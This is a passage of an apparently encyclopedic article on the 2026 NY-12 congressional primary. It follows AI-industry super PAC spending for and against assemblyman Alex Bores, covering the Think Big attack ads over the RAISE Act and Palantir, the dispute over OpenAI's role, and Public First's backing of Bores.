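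Bores suited the purpose because many people in the field considered his bill the country's most far-reaching on AI safety. Manhattan also has so many journalists that politicians elsewhere would hear about the race, and with so many candidates running, he was likely to lose. Vlasto said the network also wanted to show that Bores was an "outlier" from the broad coalition it hoped to build. He placed Bores in a "doomer" world associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable resources. Some of its members think advanced AI could threaten humanity.

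The timing may have mattered too. Governor Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act in November, and the network's first advertisement, which attacked the Act, appeared in December while she was considering changes to it. There is no direct evidence that the network had Hochul in mind, but an attack on the sponsor would have reminded her how strongly some of the industry's largest donors felt about the Act.

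Bores said he was targeted because the industry did not want a legislator who understood its business and had already beaten it once. That may well have been part of the motive, since a new member with a computer science degree and a record of passing AI legislation could have more influence on AI policy than White's remark about junior members suggests.

### The dispute over OpenAI's role

Michigan Public described Leading the Future and its affiliates as "OpenAI-aligned". The network's two largest funders are Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. OpenAI denies that the network acts on its behalf.

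The $25 million came from Greg Brockman and his wife. Leading the Future's FEC report lists OpenAI as Brockman's employer but not as a donor. On 28 May 2026 Brockman said the money was the couple's own, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. The couple had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. No other OpenAI executive gave anything close to these amounts in 2025.

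OpenAI published its own statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), on 1 June, three weeks before the primary and after employees had pressed the company about the network at a tense meeting in May. The company wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It added that it "does not direct the activities" of Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". Anthropic, by contrast, had given company money to the nonprofit on the other side and had itself announced the donation.

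The statement did not mention Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Lehane joined early conversations about founding the super PAC, and Transformer wrote that he had advised on creating the whole network, including Build American AI. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto as co-leader. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted when the group was being set up and is not currently involved. Lehane has said he advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way" and was unhappy with some of the network's activities.

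On 3 May Nathan Leamer, the executive director of the network's Build American AI, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

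The FEC filings show no donation from OpenAI to the super PACs, which supports the company's denial. They cannot show whether OpenAI gave to Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not publish its donors. OpenAI's 1 June statement covered only super PACs, candidates and campaigns, and its denial about the nonprofit came from spokespeople. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he said "OpenAI". Brockman's money reached Build American AI at least indirectly, through the main committee. That reading would reconcile Leamer's remark about funding with the company's denials. It would not fully resolve his remark about influence, because Brockman is OpenAI's serving president, even if he exercised any influence as a private donor.

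Transformer also noted that the network's positions had moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier AI, and Build American AI endorsed it shortly afterwards, with reservations about its requirement for outside audits. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The Illinois legislature had already approved it when Build American AI endorsed it. OpenAI may have influenced the network, or both may have been adjusting to a law that was going to pass anyway.

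## What the attack advertisements said

Think Big's advertising against Bores began with AI policy, moved to immigration enforcement within six weeks, and ended with the charge that an AI company had bought him. Before any of it appeared, Bores predicted that the network would avoid its real objection to him. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said in an interview for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. The first advertisement did attack him on AI, but the later ones mostly did not.

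### The RAISE Act advertisement

The first advertisement came out in December 2025. It was 42 seconds long, and Think Big spent nearly $120,000 running it on television and online, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). That doesn't buy much advertising in New York, the most expensive media market in the country, as the Democratic strategist Lis Smith told Nguyen in *AI tried to bury this politician*.

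The narrator claimed that the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork" of state regulation, stifle innovation, destroy jobs in New York and leave people no safer. The ad played ominous music and showed Bores's face looming over the state capitol in Albany. The claim about safety let the network attack a safety law without arguing against safety. The claim about jobs is hard to reconcile with a bill that covered only the few companies able to spend $100 million on training.

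The spot then showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Governor Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and "proponents of effective altruism" had attended. It followed this with a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruist causes before his fraud conviction. The narrator asked whether these two men should be shaping AI safety "for our kids". This was guilt by association, since a fundraiser's guest list does not show that Bankman-Fried had any part in the bill.

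Ordinary Manhattan voters care about jobs and children. The Hochul fundraiser would have meant little to most of them, but it mattered in Albany, where the governor was still deciding what to do with the bill.

### The turn to immigration enforcement

On 23 January 2026, Think Big bought time for a second advertisement, again on television and online. This one was about Bores's former job at Palantir, a data analytics company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The first reported purchase was $326,000, almost three times the cost of the RAISE Act advertisement.

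The narrator of the 30-second advertisement claimed that Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE" and had powered its deportations. The advertisement showed his LinkedIn page. It closed with the lines "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that," which Wright quotes in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*.

The advertisement targeted Democrats who were angry about deportations, as many were that January. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher travelled there to join the protests the weekend the advertisement began to air. The columnist Michelle Goldberg wrote in *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026) that if she lived in the district, it might have made her think twice about Bores.

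Think Big stayed on the subject through February. Early in the month, Leading the Future posted an ad on social media pointing out that Palantir employees were giving money to Bores's campaign. Bores had said in October that they gave $15,200 on his first day of fundraising, just over 1 percent of the $1.2 million he raised. The figure excluded former employees, whom he said he could not easily search for.

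A later digital advertisement said, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," NBC News reported. The January script was about what Bores himself had built and sold, while this one was about Palantir's work for ICE, which nobody disputes. But "Alex Bores' tech company" would lead many viewers to think that he owned Palantir or still worked there. He had been an employee and had left seven years earlier.

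Think Big had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against Bores by 19 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). NBC News put the figure above $1.5 million later that month.

### What Bores did at Palantir

City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) had reviewed Bores' record before the advertisement raised the issue. The president of Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, had also already criticised candidates whose careers were "deeply embedded" in the machinery behind ICE. He did not answer when City & State asked whether he was working with a rival candidate or a PAC.

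Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019. For nearly a year and a half before he left, he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He worked on contracts with the Department of Justice and the Department of Veterans Affairs, among others. He says he never worked on Palantir's contract with ICE, and his campaign says he turned down a government request to add immigration work to the Justice Department contract. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system. His campaign says the Justice Department used that software to read loan records from big banks, and that Palantir did not use it in its work for ICE.

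Palantir was working with ICE before Bores joined the company. Early in President Trump's first term, Palantir said it served only Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE division that focuses on terrorism and trafficking, and not the division that deports people. In 2017 The Intercept reported that the deportation division was also using Palantir's case management system. People inside and outside the company called on it to drop the contract, and Bores stayed for about two more years.

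This record does not support the January script. City & State found that Bores' time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, which does not show that he built and sold technology for ICE. His pay over more than four years may well have come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the available evidence indicates that he earned it on other contracts. There is even less evidence for the line about ICE running on "Bores' tech."

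Some doubt remains because the denials come mainly from Bores and his campaign. A software company can also sell the same product to several agencies, so an engineer who never worked on the ICE contract might still have written code that ICE later used. No evidence has emerged that this happened with Bores's work, but Vlasto tried to exploit the possibility by demanding to know whether ICE had used any product Bores had worked on.

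For its article *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*, Fast Company asked two current and three former Palantir employees about the advertisements. They called the campaign opportunistic. Some thought it misrepresented Bores's record, and others said Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left. Several thought the fight was more about technology industry politics than immigration.

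It would have been fairer to attack Bores for helping run the federal business of a company that served ICE, and for staying there well after the controversy became public. Both charges are true, and either might have hurt him with Manhattan Democrats.

### Why he left

"I quit Palantir specifically over its work with ICE in 2019," Bores said in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *AI companies are spending millions*. In 2022 he said that he had objected internally and quit when the company decided to renew the contract without the safeguards he had recommended.

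The dates complicate this, because ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after Bores left. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected the renewal. She said he made plans to leave once it became clear that Palantir would let the deportation division use its tools, and that he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He left after lining up a job at Merlon.ai, which made software to help banks detect money laundering. When asked how he had objected, he mentioned only conversations with colleagues.

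None of this contradicts the claim that he left because of ICE, since people who leave a job on principle often find another one first. But he left more slowly and quietly than his campaign suggests, and no public document from the time records his motive.

Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026), published on 13 February, cast further doubt on Bores's account of why he left Palantir. It reported that he had faced a claim about sexual comments at the company, and contrasted this with his statement that he had quit over the ICE contract, which it called a key part of his campaign message. The existence of the claim does not establish that it was true or that it had anything to do with his departure.

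### The demand to withdraw the advertisement

Over the weekend of 24 and 25 January, Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter, which has no legal force of its own. The letter accused the group of "false and defamatory statements" and denied that Bores had ever "enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE". The denial that he profited is the hardest to prove, because any senior employee of a company benefits to some extent from all its contracts.

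The campaign also wrote to the television stations, complaining that Think Big had placed its order too late on Friday for stations to pull the spot before Monday. Stations have to carry a candidate's own advertisements uncensored, but they can refuse one from a super PAC, and they can be liable for defamation if they air it. On Monday, City & State could not establish whether any station planned to drop the spot.

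Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist speaking generally about the practice, told City & State that such letters are for attacks that go beyond gamesmanship into "outright lying". A letter gives reporters a reason to write about the dispute, which can help or hurt the candidate who sends it.

Think Big stood by the advertisement. In a statement, Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy, saying his record showed "years spent working inside the very systems he attacks". He called on Bores to disclose everything he had done at Palantir, including his clients, products and pay. Vlasto offered no evidence that Bores had worked on the ICE contract, and instead asked him to prove that he had not. He also criticized the RAISE Act, which the advertisement had not mentioned, saying it would hand oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats".

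### The charge of hypocrisy

The Leading the Future network attacked Bores for his work at Palantir, but one of its founding backers was Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and supporter of President Trump. Bores called this "ironic" on social media.

When City & State asked about Lonsdale, Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. The filings confirm this. City & State called it "a technical distinction", and it is, because the same two consultants ran the whole network and had advertised Lonsdale's support when they launched it.

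The Brockmans donated to a pro-Trump super PAC, but the advertisement condemned Trump's deportation policy. Their politics have no bearing on whether Bores worked for ICE, but they make it unlikely that concern about deportations motivated the advertisement, and Vlasto never really claimed that it did.

### Bankman-Fried again, then Anthropic

By 20 March Think Big had again linked Bores to Bankman-Fried, this time in a mailed leaflet. The leaflet said that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried and that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", and it urged voters to "do better than Bores".

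The first claim has a solid basis. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel* confirmed the sum from state election filings. A PAC affiliated with Bankman-Fried supported Bores in the 2022 elections, when he first ran for the Assembly. He was one of only two state-level candidates in New York to get such help. Such support was much more common nationally, and CoinDesk counted 196 members of Congress who had received support from Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives.

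The second claim is exaggerated. In the last quarter of 2025, Bores raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups. Many of these groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried also belonged to, but that does not make the donors his friends. A further $364,000 came from employees of major AI companies. Think Big's spokesperson accused Bores of refusing to acknowledge the Bankman-Fried connection, and Bores's campaign did not respond to CoinDesk.

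Some of the advertising did concern AI. In May, Nguyen described mailers and advertisements that presented Bores as anti-AI and pro-regulation, and that highlighted his authorship of the RAISE Act. By then Think Big had spent an estimated $2.4 million.

The last theme was that Bores belonged to Anthropic. In May, Vlasto told Nguyen that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors, effective altruists and a network of "dark money" groups. Think Big made a similar claim in early June, in a television advertisement shown during a break in a televised candidates' debate, which said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in that break were about Bores. Think Big's came first, and the other two supported him. Bores told viewers that he was nothing like the man in the "incessant" texts, mailers and television spots.

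This attack targeted Bores's main strength. By June he was known as the candidate whom technology billionaires wanted to stop, and the obvious audience for news of his other technology backing was voters who liked him for that. Groups that Anthropic partly funded had spent more than $10 million to help him, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged about $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

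But the money came too late to explain Bores's views. The legislature passed the RAISE Act five months before Public First existed and eight months before Anthropic announced its donation to the network's nonprofit. Anthropic says the donation could not go to federal election activity. Bores also had no legal control over what these groups spent. A voter could still reasonably worry that he would feel grateful to them once in office, as they could about any candidate with rich outside supporters, including Lasher.

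Bores's rivals repeated this message. Schlossberg told him in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". City & State NY reported that Schlossberg and Lasher both argued that spending by Anthropic executives and Larsen would make him beholden to the industry. Bores dismissed such claims as MAGA talking points and said OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. Of the Think Big messages that other candidates repeated, this one helped the group most, because the candidates could deliver it to Democrats without a super PAC's name attached.

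### How much of the advertising was about AI

The table lists the advertisements and purchases in order. The last column is inferred from the content. FEC filings give the medium and cost but not the message, so the final three rows cannot be matched to a theme. A dash means no separate figure or description is available.

| Date | Medium | Reported cost | Main charge | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
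| December 2025 | Television, digital | Nearly $120,000 | The RAISE Act creates a patchwork, and Bores has ties to Bankman-Fried's circle | Voters worried about jobs and children, and officials in Albany |
| From 23 January 2026 | Television, digital | $326,000 at first | Bores built and sold technology for ICE | Opponents of deportations |
| Early February | Social media | – | Palantir employees give to Bores | Opponents of deportations |
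| February | Digital | – | "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE" | Opponents of deportations |
| March | Mail | – | Bankman-Fried's network finances Bores | Voters who distrust crypto money |
| By May | Mail and other advertisements | – | Bores wrote the RAISE Act and is against AI | Voters who did not yet know him |
| Early June | Television | – | Corporate interests have "bought and sold" Bores | Voters who liked his stand against large technology companies |
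| 8 June | Cable, streaming, digital | $267,778 | – | – |
| 11 June | Mail | $81,618 | – | – |
| 15 June | Mail | $70,738 | – | – |

Information about the June purchases comes from reports that Think Big filed with the FEC and from Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures*, a tracker based on such filings.

If the December spot was the only one about AI policy, the subject accounted for roughly 8 percent at most of the $1.5 million that Think Big had spent by the end of February. After that, the records are too thin to calculate a share. Think Big's total rose from about $2.4 million in Nguyen's May report to $7.6 million by 17 June, so more than two thirds of the spending up to that date came in the last few weeks. Reporters described the theme of that period's ads as Anthropic's supposed ownership of Bores, which involved an AI company but gave voters no argument about how to regulate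 AI.

### Why attack on another subject

Vlasto explained the ICE advertisement by saying, "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." Most of the candidates in NY-12 wanted to abolish ICE, so Think Big attacked Bores's sincerity on the issue rather than his position. In a neighbouring district, New Engagement PAC ran similar social media advertisements against Brad Lander, a former city comptroller, for keeping the city invested in "ICE-linked Palantir".

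AI regulation was a much weaker line of attack. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development, and a Pew poll that found Democrats and Republicans equally concerned about the growing use of AI. Both polls were national, but nothing suggests that Manhattan Democrats favored light regulation more than the rest of the country did. Telling them that Bores had passed a strict AI safety law might have helped him.

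The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, gave a different explanation. He said the debate over AI was still in its infancy and would develop over future elections, according to Political Bytes (2026), which summarised an NBC report on the industry's advertising. On this account, not many people yet voted on the basis of AI, so a group that wanted to win had to talk about other subjects.

Decent evidence supports Hunt's view. ArcaMax reported in June that both super PAC networks had largely avoided advertisements that mentioned AI. Public First had the popular position, so if unpopularity had been the only obstacle, its advertisements should have mentioned AI often. In Texas, where most of the money from AI groups went to candidates who wanted fewer rules, Texas Tribune (2026) noted that some of the advertisements also did not mention the technology.

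Low interest in AI explains why a group would choose another subject in an ordinary race, but it explains less in NY-12, where Bores was making AI a central issue and Think Big had reason to answer him on it. The polling probably mattered more there. The network had a serious argument for a single national standard, and it made that argument to Manhattan voters in a 42-second spot in December, six months before they voted.

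## How Bores campaigned on the money spent against him

No super PAC had threatened Bores when he declared his candidacy in October 2025. When Leading the Future later announced that it would oppose him, he began campaigning on the threat within hours. He told a panel of journalists in May 2026 that the super PAC had turned the race into a test of whether anyone could regulate AI, and that these "were not the stakes when I declared" (New York Editorial Board, *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*, 2026).

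"I appreciate how straightforward they're being about it," Bores said of the super PAC network at a workshop for journalists in Washington on 17 November, according to Bellan (2025), in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. When the network said it would spend millions against him because he might regulate its industry, he forwarded that to his constituents. He said they were already anxious about chatbots and children's mental health, about automation, and about data centres that push up electricity bills.

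Bores also replied on X when the network described the "exact profile" of politician it wanted to defeat, listing his master's degree, his two patents and his years in the technology industry. He wrote that if its backers were afraid of regulators who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he then linked to his page on ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, and asked for money from anyone who didn't want "Trump megadonors" writing technology policy.

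### The message

Most of what Bores said about the money over the next seven months was already in those posts. He described his opponents as rich supporters of Donald Trump, a useful message in a primary open only to registered Democrats. In May he named three of them: Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The label certainly fits Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported his donation to Trump's super PAC in January, several weeks after Bores first used the label.

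He also treated the attack as proof that he was the right person for the job. The Tech Oversight Project had called it "a badge of honor" on the first day. In an article for *The Nation* on 16 June 2026, a week before the vote, Bores called the spending "a credential" and recalled that Franklin Roosevelt had welcomed the hatred of his wealthy opponents in 1936. The spending is good evidence that Leading the Future wanted him to lose, but not that his policies would work.

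In the article, Bores argued more broadly that the race would influence other politicians. If the network defeated him, he wrote, a "chilling effect" would reach every statehouse and congressional office, while a victory would encourage others to run on AI regulation. This gave people far from Manhattan a reason to care about the result, but it also meant that if he lost, he would already have told other politicians to treat the loss as a warning. In the May interview, he acted out the reasoning of a member of Congress who had seen him lose and who would go on podcasts and "say nice things" about regulation but not do the work of passing a bill.

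Bores's campaign also claimed that the attack had backfired. It told supporters that the network had made an example of him, though not the one it intended, and mocked the network's ads as inept. In *The Nation*, Bores was more careful, saying that the attack would backfire only if he won.

Some of his claims were exaggerated. The article says Leading the Future "is spending $10 million" in the race, but that was the amount it had pledged, not the amount it had spent. Bores also repeatedly said that the network's donors wanted no regulation at all, although by then the network had endorsed the amended RAISE Act. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* quotes a spokesperson calling any claim that the network opposed regulation "flat wrong".

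In November, Bores asked for donations. In June, arguing that "the only answer to organized money is organized people", he instead asked readers to support unions whose members were most exposed to AI and to build a volunteer operation.

Bores conceded at about 10:15 p.m. on 23 June, at a hotel on Lexington Avenue. He congratulated Lasher and silenced a supporter who began to boo, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," but that "a handful of oligarchs" had decided to make an example of it, and "we did not back down". A week earlier he had warned that his defeat would frighten politicians everywhere. On the night, he told supporters that the fight was just beginning and that he was disappointed but not discouraged.

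### The AI programme

Besides campaigning on the super PAC money spent against him, Bores published a national AI framework in February 2026 with eight parts and 43 specific points. He told NBC News, in *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, that most of it might need reworking because the technology was moving so fast, but that Congress would never catch up unless somebody put proposals on paper.

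The proposal closest to his record was a national version of the RAISE Act. It would require independent safety testing of powerful models, confidential disclosure of their capabilities to regulators, and a way to hold developers accountable for demonstrable harm. The testing requirement resembles the outside audits that were removed from the New York bill before it passed. Bores had said in November that the industry refused to accept those audits. He told the New York Editorial Board that the state law "doesn't go far enough". He also wanted the government to plan for rapid advances in AI as the military plans for wars, and to agree on standards with allies to prevent an arms race.

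Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) listed the proposals in Bores' plan most relevant to daily life. AI tools would have to verify users' ages and obtain parental consent for children. Congress would penalise malicious deepfakes and pass a national data privacy law, which it has failed to do for more than a decade. Companies would report job changes caused by AI.

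Bores proposed giving priority for permits and grid connections to developers that ran their data centres mostly on renewable energy, paid for their own connection to the grid and contributed extra for wider upgrades. Developers that refused would wait longer. He called this "a narrow path", but thought that an industry with nearly unlimited private capital could pay for upgrades that taxpayers and utility customers would otherwise have to fund.

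In April he expanded on one item, an "AI dividend", which would make direct payments to Americans "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) described three sources of money: a tax on tokens (the small units of text in which AI companies measure use of their models), a public stake in the leading AI companies, and changes to the tax code that would weaken the incentive to invest in AI that replaces work. The money would also pay for retraining and government oversight of AI. Bores compared the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. "Meaningfully" would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide which job losses AI had caused and how many were enough to start the payments. His proposed reporting rule would supply some of the data for that decision.

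Bores estimated that 80 percent of Americans see both benefits and risks in AI, and he counted himself among them. He thought another 10 percent want to undo the technology and the remaining 10 percent want to "let it rip". He said he had cancelled ChatGPT after OpenAI hired Chris Lehane and now paid for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Bores argued that if Leading the Future really wanted a national framework, it would support him, because he was offering one. This argument leaves out their main disagreement, which was whether states could pass rules stronger than federal ones. Leading the Future wanted a single standard that would prevent them from doing so. When the New York Editorial Board asked Bores whether states should have that power, he answered, "In most cases," so his federal law would usually have set a minimum that states could exceed.

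### What the message raised

Bores raised about twice as much as his nearest rival in the last quarter of 2025. He told NBC News that only two campaigns had raised "millions of dollars — plural", his own and the super PAC attacking him. The table takes the quarterly figures from Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District* and the Manhattan shares from City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12*. The other columns come from the candidates' spring 2026 campaign filings.

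| Candidate | Raised October to December 2025 | Total by spring 2026 | Donors of more than $200, by spring | Share from Manhattan, to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | $2,236,329 | $2,873,154 | 1,142 | 16% |
| Schlossberg | $1,117,588 | $2,295,141 | 1,325 | 41% |
| Lasher | $672,450 | $2,071,992 | 1,144 | 68% |
| Conway | None reported | $3,233,721 | 1,323 | – |

The attack can explain only a small part of his fundraising lead. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, in October, almost a month before Leading the Future named him. That was more than half of his total for the quarter. At most about $1 million of the rest could have been a response to the attack, and some of that probably came in before it.

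His fundraising then slowed while the attack advertisements were running. He added roughly $640,000 between the two filings, about as much as Lasher and little more than half of what Schlossberg added. Conway, starting from zero, overtook him. The slowdown makes it hard to argue that each new advertisement brought in a large amount of money, but it doesn't prove that the appeal had stopped working, because many of Bores's early supporters may already have given the legal maximum for the primary.

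The appeal also did not bring Bores an unusually large number of substantial donors, since all four candidates had between 1,100 and 1,350 people who gave more than $200. But many of his donors gave large amounts. Transformer lists 122 contributions to him from employees of five technology companies, worth $356,550 in total, or nearly $3,000 on average. Anthropic employees gave just over half of this, $186,000 in 56 contributions. Google employees gave $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500, with smaller sums from Microsoft and Meta staff. These were personal donations, and OpenAI's president was funding the effort to defeat Bores.

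### Twelve percent from the district

City & State's review of the 2025 filings found that only 12 percent of Bores's money came from residents of NY-12, part of which he represented in the Assembly. About a quarter came from New York State and almost half from California. Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, accounted for 17 percent, slightly more than all of Manhattan. City & State attributed the pattern to his background in technology and to West Coast networks such as the effective altruism community.

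Bores's spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, replied with the campaign's main message, that "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him and he was raising money from "ordinary Americans wherever he can get it" to fight back. She also said that the more than $260,000 he had raised in the district was the second-highest sum of any candidate still in the race, and that he had raised it in less time. A candidate who raises a lot of money elsewhere can have a low local share even if he also raises a lot in the district.

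The second reply is better, and City & State agreed that Bores had raised about as much from the district as his main rivals. But its percentages imply that across Manhattan, Bores had raised about $360,000, Schlossberg about $450,000 and Lasher about $950,000. Lasher's campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, joked that her candidate was "gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts".

The campaign's message was well suited to donors in Berkeley, who could not vote in the primary. Many of them probably gave because they thought the race would affect AI policy nationally. Some voters in the district might reasonably have wanted to hear about other issues.

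### Press and endorsements

The attack brought Bores a lot of press coverage. Nguyen wrote that the two sides had turned a "once-obscure" assemblyman into the "poster child" for AI safety regulation, an example of the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. The New York Times called the race an "AI Proxy Fight" and The Wall Street Journal called it "a Bitter AI War" (Nichols, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, 2026). National podcasts invited him on. The description of one episode, Crooked Media's *This Candidacy Is a Test Case for AI Regulation* (2026), opens with the question of why people linked to Palantir were attacking Bores for having worked there.

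The endorsement that drew most clearly on the spending against Bores came from Our Revolution, a group linked to Senator Bernie Sanders. It wrote that technology billionaires were spending millions to stop him and that this "tells you everything you need to know". Bores said he thought AI regulation was a big part of the group's decision. The Forward, a Jewish news organisation, also found that his work on AI helped explain why progressive groups were backing him. His coalition included both allies and fierce critics of Mayor Zohran Mamdani.

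Unions used similar language, though most had other reasons too. New York State AFL-CIO (2026), the state's federation of unions, called him the movement's "clear choice" and cited his AI legislation and the billionaires' money. UAW Region 9A's *NYC CAP Announces Fourth Round of 2026 Endorsements* put his record on labour first, noting that he had walked the auto workers' picket lines. It mentioned AI alongside Medicare for All. The endorsement from the city's teachers' union may have had little to do with AI. City & State NY noted that Lasher had once worked for a group promoting charter schools, which the union would have held against him.

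On 12 June the retail workers' union, RWDSU (2026), condemned Bloomberg's $10 million donation to the pro-Lasher super PAC as an attempt to buy the election, and praised Bores for taking on "the AI oligarchs". By then outside groups had spent more than $10 million to elect Bores.

### Where the message was weak

In the May interview, the journalist Ben Smith asked Bores how voters should feel about a proxy war over an issue that was not among their top five concerns. Bores said that Leading the Future held a view that only a small minority shared, and that members of New York's congressional delegation were privately watching the race. He did not address AI's low ranking among voters' concerns.

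He came closer to an answer just before the vote, in NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. "People are going to care because AI is impacting their lives," he said, giving the example of a child who becomes obsessed with a chatbot. For that family, he said, this was simply a problem that needed solving. Talking about such problems is a sensible way to make AI matter to voters, and most of his programme addressed them. But he was making a prediction, and people can worry about AI and still choose their member of Congress for other reasons. His rivals evidently expected them to. Lasher, for one, talked about housing, the cost of living and his experience in government.

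Bores told voters that the race would decide whether the public had any say over AI. This was harder to argue because Lasher, his main rival, had also supported the RAISE Act, so a Democrat who wanted AI regulation could vote for either man. Bores's best reply was that what counts is a record of "actually fighting to pass real regulation and succeeding". He had that record, and Lasher, who had supported someone else's bill, did not. That difference is real, but much smaller than the choice Bores had described.

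The money spent in his favor did more damage to the message. Lasher said in a June debate that he would handle AI regulation better because he was "not backed by any of the big AI companies". In May, when Smith pointed out that spending for Bores appeared to exceed the spending against him, Bores said that others had come in "in response to try to support and equalize". The timing supports his account, since Think Big's first advertisement appeared in December and NOTUS dates the Public First network's spending for him from February. But "equalize" already understated that support in May, and by the week of the vote the network had spent about 50% more than Leading the Future.

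When NOTUS asked about Public First's spending, Bores replied, "My record here is clear," and pointed to the RAISE Act. That fairly answered the charge that the money had bought his views, but the spending still weakened his claim to be an underdog. His article in *The Nation* named Leading the Future's backers and described the money spent against him at length, but did not mention the millions that other groups were spending to elect him.

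## Who paid for the advertising in support of Bores

Four super PACs paid for the advertising in support of Bores, which he left out of his article in *The Nation*. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, spent about $13 million, roughly three quarters of the total. You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $5 million combined. Together, the four spent more than twice as much as Think Big.

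### The Public First network

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the network three months after Leading the Future launched. Its structure closely resembles Leading the Future's. The parent organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action. A bipartisan super PAC, Public First, collects donations and passes them on. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which works in Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which works in Republican ones.

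Jobs and Democracy PAC began advertising for Bores in NY-12 in February 2026 with a $450,000 purchase. Bloomberg Government reported the purchase on 19 February, when Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against him. The committee added little in March. It had spent $3.01 million by 4 June, and its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, gave a running total of $3.94 million. The committee spent more than $9 million in the last two weeks of the race.

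Citation Needed calculated that 56 percent of the network's spending across 14 races went to supporting Bores. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina received the second most support, at $1.6 million.

Most of the money came from donors whose names are not public. Transformer lists $20.74 million in receipts for Jobs and Democracy PAC by the end of September. The nonprofit, Public First Action, supplied $15.4 million of that, or about three quarters. Public First, the network's bipartisan super PAC, supplied another $4.05 million.

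Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it took in $3.41 million between April and June. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million on 4 May. Between 8 and 11 June, four other Anthropic employees and a software engineer at Google DeepMind gave a combined $2.4 million. On 12 June, according to Transformer, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then buying most of its advertising for Bores.

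Public First bought no advertising itself and filed its report on 15 July, so voters learned about these donations three weeks after the primary and ten weeks after Amodei made his.

### You Can Push Back

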